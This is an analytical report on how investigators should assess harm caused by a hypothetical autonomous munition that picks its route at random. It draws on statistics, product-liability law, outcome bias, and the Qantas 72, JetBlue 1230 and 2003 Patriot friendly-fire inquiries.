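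If the risk of harm on route 5 is 0.02 per run, the chance of 150 runs without harm is 0.98^150, or 4.8 percent. Therefore, 150 harmless runs forced onto route 5 are about as strong evidence against a flaw in the specification as the 3,000 harmless missions that the rule of three requires, because only about 150 of those missions would use route 5. Investigators who gave a flaw a 53 percent probability after the accident would lower it to about 7 percent after these runs.

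Investigators would learn very little from one harmful run out of 150. The expected number of harmful runs is 0.3 if the risk per run is 0.002 and 3 if it is 0.02, but exactly one harmful run is slightly more probable at the lower risk (22 percent, compared with 15 percent). Two harmful runs would be about seven times as probable at the higher risk.

These calculations require independent runs. A simulator that starts from identical inputs can produce the same result 150 times, which is no more informative than a single run. Engineers therefore need to vary the wind, the time of arrival and the positions of people on the ground within the range possible that day.

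The choice of test conditions can also mislead investigators. Suppose a market takes place under route 5 on one day in ten, and the risk is 0.02 on market days and zero on other days. The average is then 0.002, as the approvers assumed. If the accident happened on a market day and engineers reproduce only that day, they will find a risk of 0.02 and may wrongly conclude that the approvers' figure was ten times too low. They should also run the flight under a representative mix of conditions. Here the approvers had the right average but missed an easy precaution, closing route 5 on market days.

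Simulated runs have a more serious weakness. If the simulator uses the same map as the approvers, and that map shows an empty area, the simulated munition will harm nobody in every run. Harmless runs are evidence against a flaw only if the information about who was on the ground comes from another source, such as a new survey or the residents.

### Looking for a safer distribution

To compare distributions, investigators need a measure of unpredictability. Gittis and colleagues use entropy, which for routes with probabilities p_i is:

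H = −Σ p_i × log2(p_i)

A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and the approved distribution has about 2.04 bits. If the approvers had left out route 5 and divided its 5 percent among routes 2, 3 and 4, the probabilities would have been 0.40, 0.27, 0.22 and 0.11. That would have kept the ceiling of 0.40 but lowered the entropy to about 1.87 bits. The table compares these two distributions with two other possibilities.

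| Probabilities of routes 1 to 5 | Entropy in bits | Defender covering one route guesses right | Defender covering two routes guesses right | Risk per mission if route 5 carries 0.002 | Risk per mission if route 5 carries 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 (approved) | 2.04 | 40% | 65% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.40, 0.265, 0.22, 0.11, 0.005 | 1.91 | 40% | 66.5% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
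| 0.40, 0.27, 0.22, 0.11, 0 | 1.87 | 40% | 67% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0 | 2.00 | 25% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last two columns depend on the assumption that routes 1 to 4 are harmless, so this comparison is only as reliable as the audit.

A loss of 0.17 bits is hard to interpret on its own because its effect depends on how many routes the enemy can defend. If the defender can cover only one route, dropping route 5 makes no difference, because the defender's best guess still succeeds 40 percent of the time. If the defender can cover two, the share of munitions that meet a defended route rises from 65 to 67 percent, which is 40 more munitions over 2,000 missions. If the defender shoots down all 40, the military loses them to avoid an expected 0.2 harms under the approvers' assumption, or 2 harms if the specification is flawed. That is 200 munitions lost per wrongful attack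 avoided in the first case and 20 in the second. An inquiry that calls the four-route distribution better should state which of these ratios it is using.

The second row is a compromise. Cutting the chance of choosing route 5 to half a percent would have kept the overall risk at the approved 1 in 10,000 even if the true risk on that route was 0.02.

Using routes 1 to 4 equally looks even better. It removes the risk and makes the munition harder to intercept than the approved distribution does, while losing only 0.04 bits. The approvers must have had some reason outside the table for favoring route 1, perhaps because the others take longer or use more fuel. A simulation by Gittis and colleagues shows how large such drawbacks can be. A delivery robot had to recharge at one of three stations, and each path carried a penalty based on the time needed to cross the terrain. When the robot didn't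 have to vary its station, it always used the one near the main road. When it had to choose each station with a probability between 30 and 40 percent, the average penalty rose from 8.7 to 21.4. Investigators would need the equivalent figures for the munition before calling its uneven distribution unreasonable.

The same research includes a method that can find the lowest average harm a set of limits allows. It gives the least harmful routes as much probability as the limits permit and gives the rest the minimum. If the only limit is the ceiling of 0.40, the distributions with the lowest average harm never use route 5. But if the approvers also required every route to have a probability of at least 5 percent, perhaps to make the defender keep some guns on that side, the approved distribution already has the lowest average harm those limits allow. Investigators would then have to examine the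 5 percent minimum itself.

### Manufacturing and design defects in US law

American courts have long experience with products that work as designed and still hurt someone. A military inquiry need not follow civilian product law, but it can borrow the distinctions. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential summary of the law that courts can choose to adopt, divides product defects into three categories. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a textbook chapter, reproduces the definitions:

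- A product has a manufacturing defect if it "departs from its intended design," even if the maker took all possible care.
- A product is defective in design if a "reasonable alternative design" could have reduced or avoided its foreseeable risks, and leaving out that alternative makes the product not reasonably safe.
- A product is defective because of inadequate instructions or warnings if reasonable ones could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and leaving them out makes the product not reasonably safe.

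The Texas case *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007) shows why courts separate manufacturing defects from design defects. A man lost control of a nearly new pickup truck whose rear axle assembly had come apart. He blamed a manufacturing defect, while Ford argued that the assembly had broken when he hit two parked cars and the curb. A jury found for the driver, but the Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the judge had not told the jurors that a manufacturing defect requires a deviation from the maker's specifications or planned output. Without that requirement, the jurors might have found the design defective without deciding whether a safer one existed. The court added that in Texas a malfunction alone does not generally prove a defect. The plaintiff must identify a specific defect and rule out other causes.

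A faithful draw of route 5 is not a manufacturing defect under this definition, because the munition did what its specification allowed. It can show a design defect only if there was a reasonable alternative. A Texas statute requires the claimant to prove that a safer alternative existed and that the defect was a producing cause of the injury. If the commanders did not know that one flight in 20 would take route 5, the instructions might also be defective.

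The mistyped cut-off is harder to classify because it is both a malfunction and a design defect in the engineering sense. In *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs*, Twerski and Henderson (2009) describe a special group of designs that malfunction and so defeat their own purpose, and regard them as functionally equivalent to manufacturing defects. The cut-off seems to belong to this group, so a court might not ask for an alternative design, and if it did, the obvious alternative would be the correct number.

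Twerski and Henderson, who drafted this part of the Restatement, say they wanted the alternative-design test to capture Judge Learned Hand's formula for negligence, under which someone is at fault for omitting a precaution if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. For the munition, B includes the 40 additional interceptions and P × L covers the harms avoided. The formula provides no rate for weighing lost munitions against wrongful deaths.

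They also separate the search for a safer version of a product from the question of whether the whole category does more harm than good. They argue that courts have good reasons to attempt only the first. Comparing four routes with five belongs to that first task. Someone who thinks that no munition should choose its own route will find the comparison irrelevant, and an accident inquiry is poorly placed to settle that disagreement.

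An alternative has to lower the risk over all possible draws, and avoiding the accident in a replay with the same random number is no evidence that it does. The four-route distribution has cut-offs at 0.40, 0.67 and 0.89, so the logged number, 0.97, would have selected route 4 and nobody would have been hurt. But the approved program would also have avoided this accident if the programmer had listed the routes in reverse order, because 0.97 would then have selected route 1. Reversing the list leaves every probability unchanged, so it does not reduce the risk.

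### How the wording of the specification affects the category

Whether a product has a manufacturing defect depends on what its maker intended, and software makers can state their intentions in very different ways. In The ALI Adviser's *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, the law professor Mark Geistfeld compares AI safety measures with an airbag. The manufacturer intends the airbag to inflate in response to particular physical triggers. If it does so and a passenger is still injured, the airbag has not departed from its design. AI developers often set a goal such as "do not crash" instead, so every crash departs from what they intended. Geistfeld argues that the Restatement's definition would impose a "perfection tax" on safety measures by making developers strictly liable for every crash, however careful they had been and however unavoidable the failure.

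The harmful flight complied with the munition's specification if the specification says "take route 5 with probability 0.05," but violated it if it says "never harm civilians." The second version is a hard constraint that no munition with a known risk of 0.002 on one of its routes could satisfy, so the approvers would have signed a promise that contradicted their own figures. Investigators should check the approval documents for both kinds of statement.

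Geistfeld's solution is to ask whether the product was more dangerous than consumers would expect after an adequate warning, which is a version of the older consumer-expectations test. *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune 2024) reports that about half of US states have eliminated or restricted that test in favor of weighing risks against benefits. The test is poorly suited to weapons. The commander who launches the munition may know about the 5 percent and not be surprised by the flight, but the people living under route 5 received no warning and are not consumers of the product.

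### Outcome bias

Anyone who has seen the damage under route 5 may find it obvious that the munition should never have flown there. If the harm had happened under route 4, the same person might have wanted to remove route 4 instead. Psychologists have studied this tendency, called *outcome bias*, by giving people everything the decision-maker knew and varying only the outcome.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy but killed 8 percent of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. The students knew the 8 percent figure in both versions, so the death gave them no new information about how good the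 choice was.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The difference was larger than in the original, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations. It was 0.64 even among participants who said that outcomes should not count, although that estimate was imprecise. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, the average rating was 1.66 after a success and 0.88 after a death. The printed questionnaire appears to give a risk of 8 percent in the successful version and 2 percent in the fatal one. If participants saw those figures, they rated the safer operation lower.

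A related problem, *hindsight bias*, affects the estimate of the risk itself. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, told 76 students about a city that could pay a bridge operator $100,000 a year to prevent a flood that would cost $1 million. Hiring the operator was worthwhile if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10 percent. Only 24 percent of the students who considered the question before any flood would have hired the operator, but 57 percent of those who learned that a flood had happened said the city should have done so. Some of the second group heard a judge warn them about hindsight and ask them to imagine other outcomes, but this made practically no difference.

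The participants in these studies were students and volunteers, and most judged short medical stories. Professional investigators who spend months on a case may do better, or they may become more attached to an explanation. The failure of the judge's warning is still a reason not to rely on investigators' good intentions. Blinding could help, as it does in classifying casualties. Reviewers who do not know about the accident could read the approval file mixed in with files for weapons that have harmed nobody, and state which approvals they would have signed.

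### What the approvers could have known

The usual way to avoid hindsight is to judge the approval by the information available when it was given. The Restatement limits design defects to foreseeable risks, and Twerski and Henderson report that most American courts do not hold sellers responsible for information unavailable at the time of sale.

Investigators should still take the accident into account. The law review article *Hindsight Evidence* criticizes courts for not systematically considering outcomes as possible evidence of how probable the harm was beforehand. Baron and Hershey also accept that outcomes can be informative, and give the example of drawing cards from a deck. Someone who does not know the proportion of red cards can learn about it by drawing, but not if they already know that the deck is an ordinary one and return each card before drawing again.

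Once investigators have verified that the munition's route selector has a 5 percent chance of choosing route 5, the selector is like the ordinary deck, and they learn nothing about it from one more draw of route 5. The risk to people under the route is like the unknown deck. The accident is evidence that this risk was higher than 0.002, but it is not a reason to decide that a risk of 0.002 would have been too high.

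"Available" information should include what the approvers could have found with reasonable effort. If satellite images from the month before approval showed new houses under route 5, using an older map does not excuse the approvers. If families moved in a year later, the original approval may have been reasonable, but the specification had become false by the day of the accident, and someone should have updated it. The specification can be defective even if nobody could have known about the families, and the military has to change it once it finds out. Investigators should decide separately who is responsible for the defect.

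In this example, the approval was open to question even without hindsight. The approvers' figures showed that route 5 carried all of the known risk, and simple arithmetic would have shown that they could leave it out without exceeding the ceiling of 0.40. Their file should therefore give a reason for keeping it. If they compared four routes with five and kept the fifth because they expected a defender who could cover two at once, investigators may disagree with the decision but can hardly call it careless. If nobody made the comparison, that was a fault when they signed the approval, whether or not the munition later hurt anyone.

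## Rare triggers and design limits in airliner accident investigations

A harmful flight on route 5 combines a chance event with a possible mistake in the approval, and airliner investigators have dealt with a similar combination. On October 7, 2008, a sensor unit on Qantas Flight 72 began sending false readings, and a weakness in the flight-control software made the aircraft dive suddenly in response to some of them. Investigators never established what set off the false readings, but they found the software weakness, which every aircraft of the type shared, and the manufacturer removed it.

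### Investigations that do not assign blame

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that founded the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), makes preventing further accidents the only purpose of a civil air accident investigation. Courts or other bodies deal with blame and liability separately. Pilots and engineers are more likely to admit a mistake if investigators are not building a case against them.

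The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) followed this rule in *In-flight upset* (2011), its report on the Qantas flight. It calls an event or condition a "contributing safety factor" if it increased the risk and, without it, the accident would probably not have happened or would probably have been less serious. Several factors can meet this test in one accident. A factor is also a "safety issue" if it belongs to an organization or system, rather than to one person or moment, and could endanger future operations.

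These definitions fit the munition well. If it drew route 5 faithfully and the approvers had relied on an outdated map, the draw and the map could both be contributing factors, because the harm would probably not have happened if either had been absent. Only the map would be a safety issue, since that draw cannot endanger anyone again.

The Chicago Convention covers civil aircraft, so no such rule binds a military that investigates its own weapon. Some armed forces have adopted a similar separation anyway. After a serious aircraft accident, the US Air Force convenes a safety board that can promise witnesses confidentiality. Commanders may not use the board's privileged findings for discipline. A separate accident board then prepares a public report that can support legal claims and disciplinary action. Some friendly-fire inquiries have led to such discipline. The accident board receives the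 wreckage and flight data but not the confidential testimony. In the route 5 case, both boards could examine the seed log, but a programmer's admission that they mistyped a cut-off might reach only the safety board.

### How two false readings caused a dive

Flight 72 was an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet with 315 people on board. Like other modern airliners, it constantly measured its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift, so the flight-control computers push the nose down automatically.

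Three sensor units supplied the angle. The computers normally used the average of units 1 and 2, and compared each with the median of all three. If unit 1 or 2 differed too much from the median, the computers ignored both new readings and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If the discrepancy lasted more than one second, they rejected the faulty unit for the rest of the flight.

This method coped with a single spike, a steady drift or a permanent jump. The weakness was in the return to normal operation. When the 1.2 seconds were over, the computers accepted the next readings from units 1 and 2 without comparing them with the third. The ATSB describes the first dive as follows:

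1. Unit 1 had been sending spikes for two minutes when one of them triggered the 1.2-second hold. The computers kept using the last good value, 2.3 degrees.
2. The spike ended within a second, too soon for the computers to reject the unit.
3. A second spike was present when the hold ended. Unit 1 reported 50.6 degrees, while unit 2 correctly reported 2.3.
4. The computers averaged the two readings and got about 26 degrees, which indicated a stall. They moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by 10 degrees to bring the nose down.

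For about 1.8 seconds, the captain's control stick had no effect on the aircraft's pitch. The dive threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. A second, weaker dive followed less than three minutes later, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia. The accident injured 119 people, 12 of them seriously.

Stall protection supplied 4 of the 10 degrees of elevator movement on Flight 72. If the average had come out above 30 degrees, the computers would have switched to a mode without that protection, so a larger error would have done less damage. Testers who tried only the most extreme readings would therefore have seen a milder response.

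Airbus engineers reconstructed the sequence in a simulator. They first showed that the recorded elevator movements were enough to explain the dive, which ruled out turbulence. They also showed that two spikes 1.2 seconds apart could account for those movements, while the pilots' inputs could not. The computers had followed their program, so the investigators then examined how Airbus had developed it.

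### The trigger that investigators could not identify

The spikes probably arose when the processor in unit 1 attached the label of one measurement to the value of another. After a restart, the unit worked normally, and extensive tests failed to reproduce the fault. The ATSB considered eight possible triggers:

| Possible trigger | Some of the evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Software bug | Most of about 8,000 units ran the same software, but only two are known to have had the fault | Very unlikely |
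| Corrupted software | Checks after the flights found the software intact | Very unlikely |
| Hardware fault, such as a broken connection | Inspections and tests found none | Very unlikely |
| Heat, vibration or other physical conditions | Conditions were normal, and stress tests did not reproduce the fault | Very unlikely |
| Interference from the aircraft's own systems | Tests found no problem but could not recreate the exact conditions | Unlikely |
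| Interference from passengers' devices or cargo | No suspicious source | Very unlikely |
| Interference from outside the aircraft | No source strong enough | Very unlikely |
| Particle strike | Nobody had tested the affected units for it | Not enough evidence |

A naval radio station near Learmonth attracted public attention because it was transmitting during all three known cases of the fault, including Flight 72. But engineers had designed the units to withstand a current 25,000 times stronger than the station's signal would have induced on Flight 72.

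A particle strike was harder to assess. High-energy particles from space hit the upper atmosphere and produce showers of other particles, especially neutrons, which can flip bits in a computer chip. Radiation levels were normal in all three cases, but that does not rule out a strike, because some particles are always present at cruising altitude.

The unit's manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, estimated that a unit of the affected type would have a flipped bit about once every 51,000 hours. Units of this model had operated for 128 million hours by April 2010. If they had all been of the affected type, they would have had about 2,500 flipped bits, yet there were only three known cases of the spike fault. If a particle caused the fault, it must therefore have hit an unusually sensitive spot or done something rarer than flipping a single bit.

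In 2005 tests, neutron bombardment shut down units of this model and corrupted their software, but it never produced the spikes. Only one test run used the same type of processor module as the affected units. An expert told the ATSB that the best approach would be to bombard the affected units themselves with neutrons of many energies. Airbus and Northrop Grumman did not think this worthwhile, partly because more common failures might stop a unit before the rare one appeared. The investigators eventually concluded that the test was impracticable.

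The investigators therefore neither identified a particle strike as the cause nor ruled one out. SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, a later article on a Belgian solar research website, wrongly says they found a strike extremely unlikely. In discussing particle strikes, the ATSB used "extremely unlikely" only for two separate strikes on the same transistor in one unit. A weapon inquiry should take similar care not to report that deception was extremely unlikely when its finding is only that it could not test for deception.

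### Two faults in the same unit

The three known faults occurred in September 2006, October 2008 and December 2008. The first two involved the same unit, number 4167. If all 8,000 units were equally likely to fail, any given pair of faults would have a 1 in 8,000 chance of involving the same unit. Three faults make three pairs, so the chance that at least two faults would share a unit is about 3 in 8,000, or 1 in 2,700.

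Units that fly more have more opportunities to fail, which makes a coincidence more likely. But even if a quarter of the units had done all the flying, the chance would be only about 1 in 670.

A weakness in a small group of units explains the pattern much better than a fault common to all of them. To illustrate with invented numbers, if only ten units had been susceptible, the chance of a repeat would have been 28 percent, about 750 times higher than if all the units were alike. With 100, it would have been 3 percent, about 80 times higher. The third fault is consistent with such a weakness, because it occurred in unit 4122, whose processor module had components from the same manufacturing batches as unit 4167's, or adjacent ones. The ATSB concluded that unit 4167 probably had a marginal hardware weakness that made it less resistant to some kind of trigger.

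There are reasons not to take the 1 in 2,700 too literally. Unit 4167 was on the same aircraft both times, so something about the aircraft could also explain the repeat, although tests of its wiring found no problem. All three faults happened at one airline, within a fairly small area, and in a unit mounted in the same position. People who look for similarities among three events will usually find some, and they may then calculate the probability of only the most striking one.

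The known cases may also be an incomplete sample. In 2006, the fault looked like nuisance warnings and the aircraft flew normally, so nobody investigated it in detail. Airlines generally recorded such problems by aircraft and type of equipment, not by the unit's serial number. If other airlines had the same fault and never recognized it, unit 4167's share of the faults would look larger than it was. Militaries can avoid this problem by recording which individual weapon and processor were involved in every anomaly, including harmless ones.

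Replacing unit 4167 would not have been enough, because the December 2008 fault happened in a different unit and all A330s and the related A340s still had the software weakness. During that fault, the crew followed a new emergency procedure and switched off the faulty part of the unit after 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not dive.

### Finding and fixing the design limit

In 1991 and 1992, Airbus engineers unknowingly introduced the 1.2-second weakness into the software while redesigning how it processed the angle of attack. They were fixing a problem that test flights had revealed before regulators certified the aircraft. In their safety assessment, they identified the danger that false readings could cause a dive, but they missed this way it could happen. The sensor manufacturer's list of possible failures did not include repeated spikes, so the engineers had no specific reason to test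 for them.

The ATSB calls the weakness a "design limitation." The investigators named several features that would have prevented or reduced the problem, such as checking the angle of attack against the aircraft's pitch, but acknowledged that they were judging with hindsight. They also found that the safety assessment had met the industry standards of its time. They could not establish exactly why the assessment had missed the weakness, partly because they had limited information about work done almost 20 years earlier. This is a good reason to keep a weapon's full approval file for as long as it is in service.

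The engineers might have found the weakness by systematically testing different inputs in each mode of operation, especially during changes between modes. The munition goes through similar changes when planners close a route and the program recalculates the probabilities, or when the program restarts after a fault.

Airbus made the spikes harmless without knowing what had caused them. Eight days after the accident, it told crews to switch off any unit that showed signs of the fault. By November 2009, all of the airline's A330s had interim software without the 1.2-second hold. The new software also rejects a sensor for the rest of the flight if its readings keep oscillating.

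The risk of a dive was the probability of the spikes multiplied by the probability that the software would turn them into a dive. The new software greatly reduced the second probability, although the spikes remained unexplained. The munition's risk per mission is a similar product, so investigators can recommend making route 5 safer, or closing it, before they know whether a faithful draw sent the munition there.

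### One accident in 28 million flight hours

European certification guidance sets lower probability limits for more severe failures. A "hazardous" failure, which may seriously injure or kill a relatively small proportion of the people on board, should have a probability of no more than about 1 in 10 million per flight hour. A "catastrophic" failure, which may destroy the aircraft, should have a probability below 1 in a billion per flight hour.

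By the end of 2009, A330s and A340s had flown more than 28 million hours with one accident of this kind. The ATSB calculated a rate of 0.36 per 10 million flight hours and judged this to be within the range for a hazardous failure. But this best estimate is based on a single event, so the true rate could be considerably higher.

The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which there would be only a 5 percent chance of seeing no more than one accident. If μ is the expected number of accidents, the Poisson formula gives:

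e^(−μ) × (1 + μ) = 0.05

The solution is μ ≈ 4.74, and dividing it by 28 million hours gives an upper bound of about 1.7 in 10 million per hour. This exceeds the permitted 1 in 10 million, so the record did not prove that the aircraft met the requirement. The record was consistent with the requirement, however, because at exactly the permitted rate the expected number of accidents would have been 2.8, and the chance of no more than one would have been 23 percent. The aircraft would have needed about 47 million hours with only one accident to bring the upper bound down to the limit.

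The choice of severity category mattered even more than this uncertainty. If the investigators had classified the dive as catastrophic, the estimated rate would have been about 36 times the limit. They had good reasons not to, since the elevator movement was close to the largest the two automatic corrections could produce, and the aircraft lost only 690 feet in the first dive. Near the ground, the corrections were partly or completely inactive. In simulations just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet.

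Even so, the ATSB classified the software weakness as a "significant safety issue," a category for risks that are acceptable only if kept as low as reasonably practicable. Airbus could remove the weakness at a reasonable cost, so a permitted rate did not justify leaving it in place.

### The A320 upset of October 2025

In a more recent case, the manufacturer acted quickly, before anyone had established the cause. On October 30, 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, was at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose suddenly dropped. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 22 people had minor injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating (case ENG26LA004), and the independent website NTSB Reports reproduces the board's factual account.

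The suspected weakness is in the elevator and aileron computer (ELAC), which moves control surfaces on the tail and wings. France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, reports in its preliminary notice, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, that the dive lasted four to five seconds and probably happened during a switch from one ELAC to another. If so, the A320 and the Qantas A330 both failed during a transition.

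Airbus suspected that radiation had corrupted data in an ELAC running a recent software version, L104. On November 28, 29 days after the flight, it told airlines to return to the previous version, L103+, and European and US regulators required a fix the same day. A few days later, fewer than 100 of the about 6,000 potentially affected aircraft still needed the modification, according to Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*.

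A software version can change what happens after a particle hits a computer, though not how many particles hit it. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes some common protections. Several channels can perform the same calculation and outvote one that goes wrong. A program can also keep three copies of an important value and, if a particle changes one, restore it from the other two. Daniels, a software safety engineer, suspects that L104 added a function without enough protection of this kind, but says this is a guess.

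He is also surprised that the upset happened so soon after the software's release, and takes this as a sign that flipped bits are fairly common and most aircraft software handles them. That may be right, but a single early event is weak evidence, because even a very rare failure can happen soon after a release.

Airbus corrected the software much faster than it had after Flight 72 because it could return to an earlier version. A military could fix the mistyped cut-off the same way if it had kept a correct version of the route selector. Returning to an earlier version would not fix the flawed specification, since every version would send munitions over the same houses.

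### The dispute over radiation

Airbus explained the A320 recall by saying that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls" (quoted in Runway Girl Network's *EASA issues Emergency AD for software fix on A320 Family aircraft*). Space-weather researchers questioned the word "intense." According to a University of Surrey statement, the aircraft would have met only normal radiation for its altitude on October 30, and the large increase came on November 11.

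The SIDC article therefore describes a cosmic ray from outside the solar system as more likely than solar radiation. It reports that Airbus tested various scenarios on a simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruled out everything except a particle strike. Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?*, however, reports that researchers do not know whether the Sun was responsible.

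Normal radiation levels are evidence against a solar storm but only weak evidence against a particle strike, since particles hit aircraft every day. The radiation explanation is weaker in its reliance on elimination, which works only if the list of scenarios was complete. For example, a timing error in the switch between computers could go undetected if the simulator did not reproduce the flight's exact conditions. Airbus has not published enough of its analysis for outsiders to judge this.

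In its published account, the NTSB gives no probable cause and describes the investigation as ongoing, as it still was when Daniels wrote in May 2026. The NTSB reports that Airbus found "a concern with ELAC software design as a possible contributing factor." The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA (2026), instead describes the possible factor as a "malfunction" of the computer, and warns that in the worst case an uncommanded elevator movement could load the aircraft's structure beyond its strength.

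Both descriptions can be true. If a particle flipped a bit, that computer malfunctioned, and if the software failed to contain the error, every aircraft with L104 had a design defect. On Flight 72, too, a fault in one sensor unit and a weakness in the fleet's software both contributed to the dive. An inquiry that had to choose between "random event" and "design defect" would have left out one of the causes.

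### A random choice made on purpose

The comparison with airliners has limits. Engineers can make a sensor spike or a particle-induced bit flip harmless without giving up anything useful, but the munition's random choice is part of its purpose. Investigators therefore have to judge which routes and probabilities were acceptable, and cannot simply recommend removing the randomness.

The approvers also have less excuse than the Airbus engineers did. Nobody had seen repeated spikes before the accident, and investigators could not reproduce them afterward, even with the faulty unit. Route 5, however, was on the approvers' own list, and their engineers could have tested it at any time. The approvers must have known that a flight along Route 5 was possible, although the risk on that route may still have been hard to discover.

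A random weapon's seed log can show investigators whether the program chose route 5 correctly, provided the log does not burn with the munition. The ATSB could not make a comparable check for a particle strike, which usually leaves no record of where it hit.

Past experience also predicts natural triggers better than it predicts a weapon's future risks, because an enemy can adapt to the munition's behavior. Particle strikes vary with altitude and solar activity, but not in response to an aircraft's design. A fleet of munitions could fly 2,000 missions at exactly the approved rate of harm and become much more dangerous on the next, without any change to its software.

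## What friendly-fire inquiries found about air-defense systems

During the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Investigators of these incidents, and of later ones involving other air-defense systems, had to explain how a weapon and its crew could follow the rules and still hit the wrong target. An inquiry would face the same problem if an autonomous weapon chose at random, correctly followed its approved probability distribution, and still caused harm. The friendly-fire investigators had no such distribution to check, because none of the systems involved was designed to choose at random.

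### How a Patriot battery classified its targets

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a van from which the crew controls them. The US Army introduced Patriot in the early 1980s to defend against aircraft, but used it mainly against ballistic missiles after the 1991 Gulf War. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, notes that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in the 2003 war. But batteries could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals.

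The battery's computer compared each object on the radar with programmed criteria for hostile missiles. The criteria covered flight profile and other characteristics, including whether the object answered an IFF signal. When an object met the criteria, the crew's screen showed a missile symbol, and the crew had to decide whether to fire.

People wrote these criteria, so investigators could read them and ask why they were so broad. That is harder with a learned classifier, because nobody wrote down its rules. Written rules should also give the same answer for the same radar data, so engineers can replay a classification without a random seed if the battery saved the data.

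The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very wide in 2003 because the programmers had based them on the many types available worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have. Wide criteria make the computer less likely to miss an unfamiliar missile, but more likely to classify an aircraft as a missile.

### The loss of the Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, two Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The second, ZG710, had just begun its descent and was at about 17,900 feet. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry, describes what happened next:

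1. As the Tornado descended, its flight profile met the Patriot criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The symbol on the screen showed one coming directly toward the battery.
2. The battery sent an IFF signal and received no answer.
3. The crew, who had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, fired in self-defense. The missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

The battery could have identified the Tornado through either of two modes of the IFF system. Mode 4 uses encrypted signals. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, and a Mode 4 reply from the Tornado would have prevented the engagement. Mode 1 is unencrypted, and all coalition aircraft used it in Iraq, but nobody had loaded its codes into the battery.

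The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault the crew did not know about. Ground staff had successfully tested Mode 4 before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times. A British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had not reported a problem. But the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered an IFF signal during its mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure, because some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit.

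### One accident, two official findings

US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs US military operations in the Middle East, announced its own conclusions in May 2004. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports CENTCOM's conclusion that the Patriot system misidentified the Tornado because the aircraft's transponder had failed. The Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. Investigators found no negligence, and the military charged and disciplined no one.

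The British government released its summary on May 14. A defense minister, Caplin (2004), told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The board had found eight contributory factors:

| Factor | What the British board found |
|---|---|
| Classification criteria | They should have been much narrower, based on the known threat from Iraq |
| Rules of engagement | They were not robust enough to stop a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft that had been classified as a missile |
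| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system, and had little practice in recognizing false alarms |
| Autonomous operation | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a limited picture of the airspace |
| Patriot IFF procedures | The battery lacked the Mode 1 codes |
| The Tornado's IFF | It had a fault unknown to the crew |
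| Routes and airspace control | The return procedures did not take account of where the Patriot batteries were |
| Instructions to aircrew | The guidance on flying without IFF was misleading |

"Autonomous" here means that the battery was working without a direct link to its headquarters, not that the machine selected targets without a human.

The two findings agree on the main facts. The British board also accepted that the Patriot crew had complied with the rules of engagement, but then asked whether those rules were good enough. CENTCOM's public statement was a short news release, so its full investigation may have gone further.

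Of the four explanations, CENTCOM emphasized a malfunction, though in the aircraft rather than the weapon. The British board also cited a flawed specification. These explanations call for different fixes. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties in the war. If IFF had failed on 1 percent of them, an invented figure, about 410 flights would have been unable to identify themselves. Repairing one Tornado would have protected only that aircraft, whereas narrower criteria could have protected many of the others.

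The British board had little power to change those criteria because the Patriot belonged to the US. The eight recommendations in the Ministry of Defence summary include a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and an IFF check after each takeoff, but no direct proposal to narrow the Patriot criteria. The board recommended sending its full report to the American investigators and having British liaison officers follow up on what the US did.

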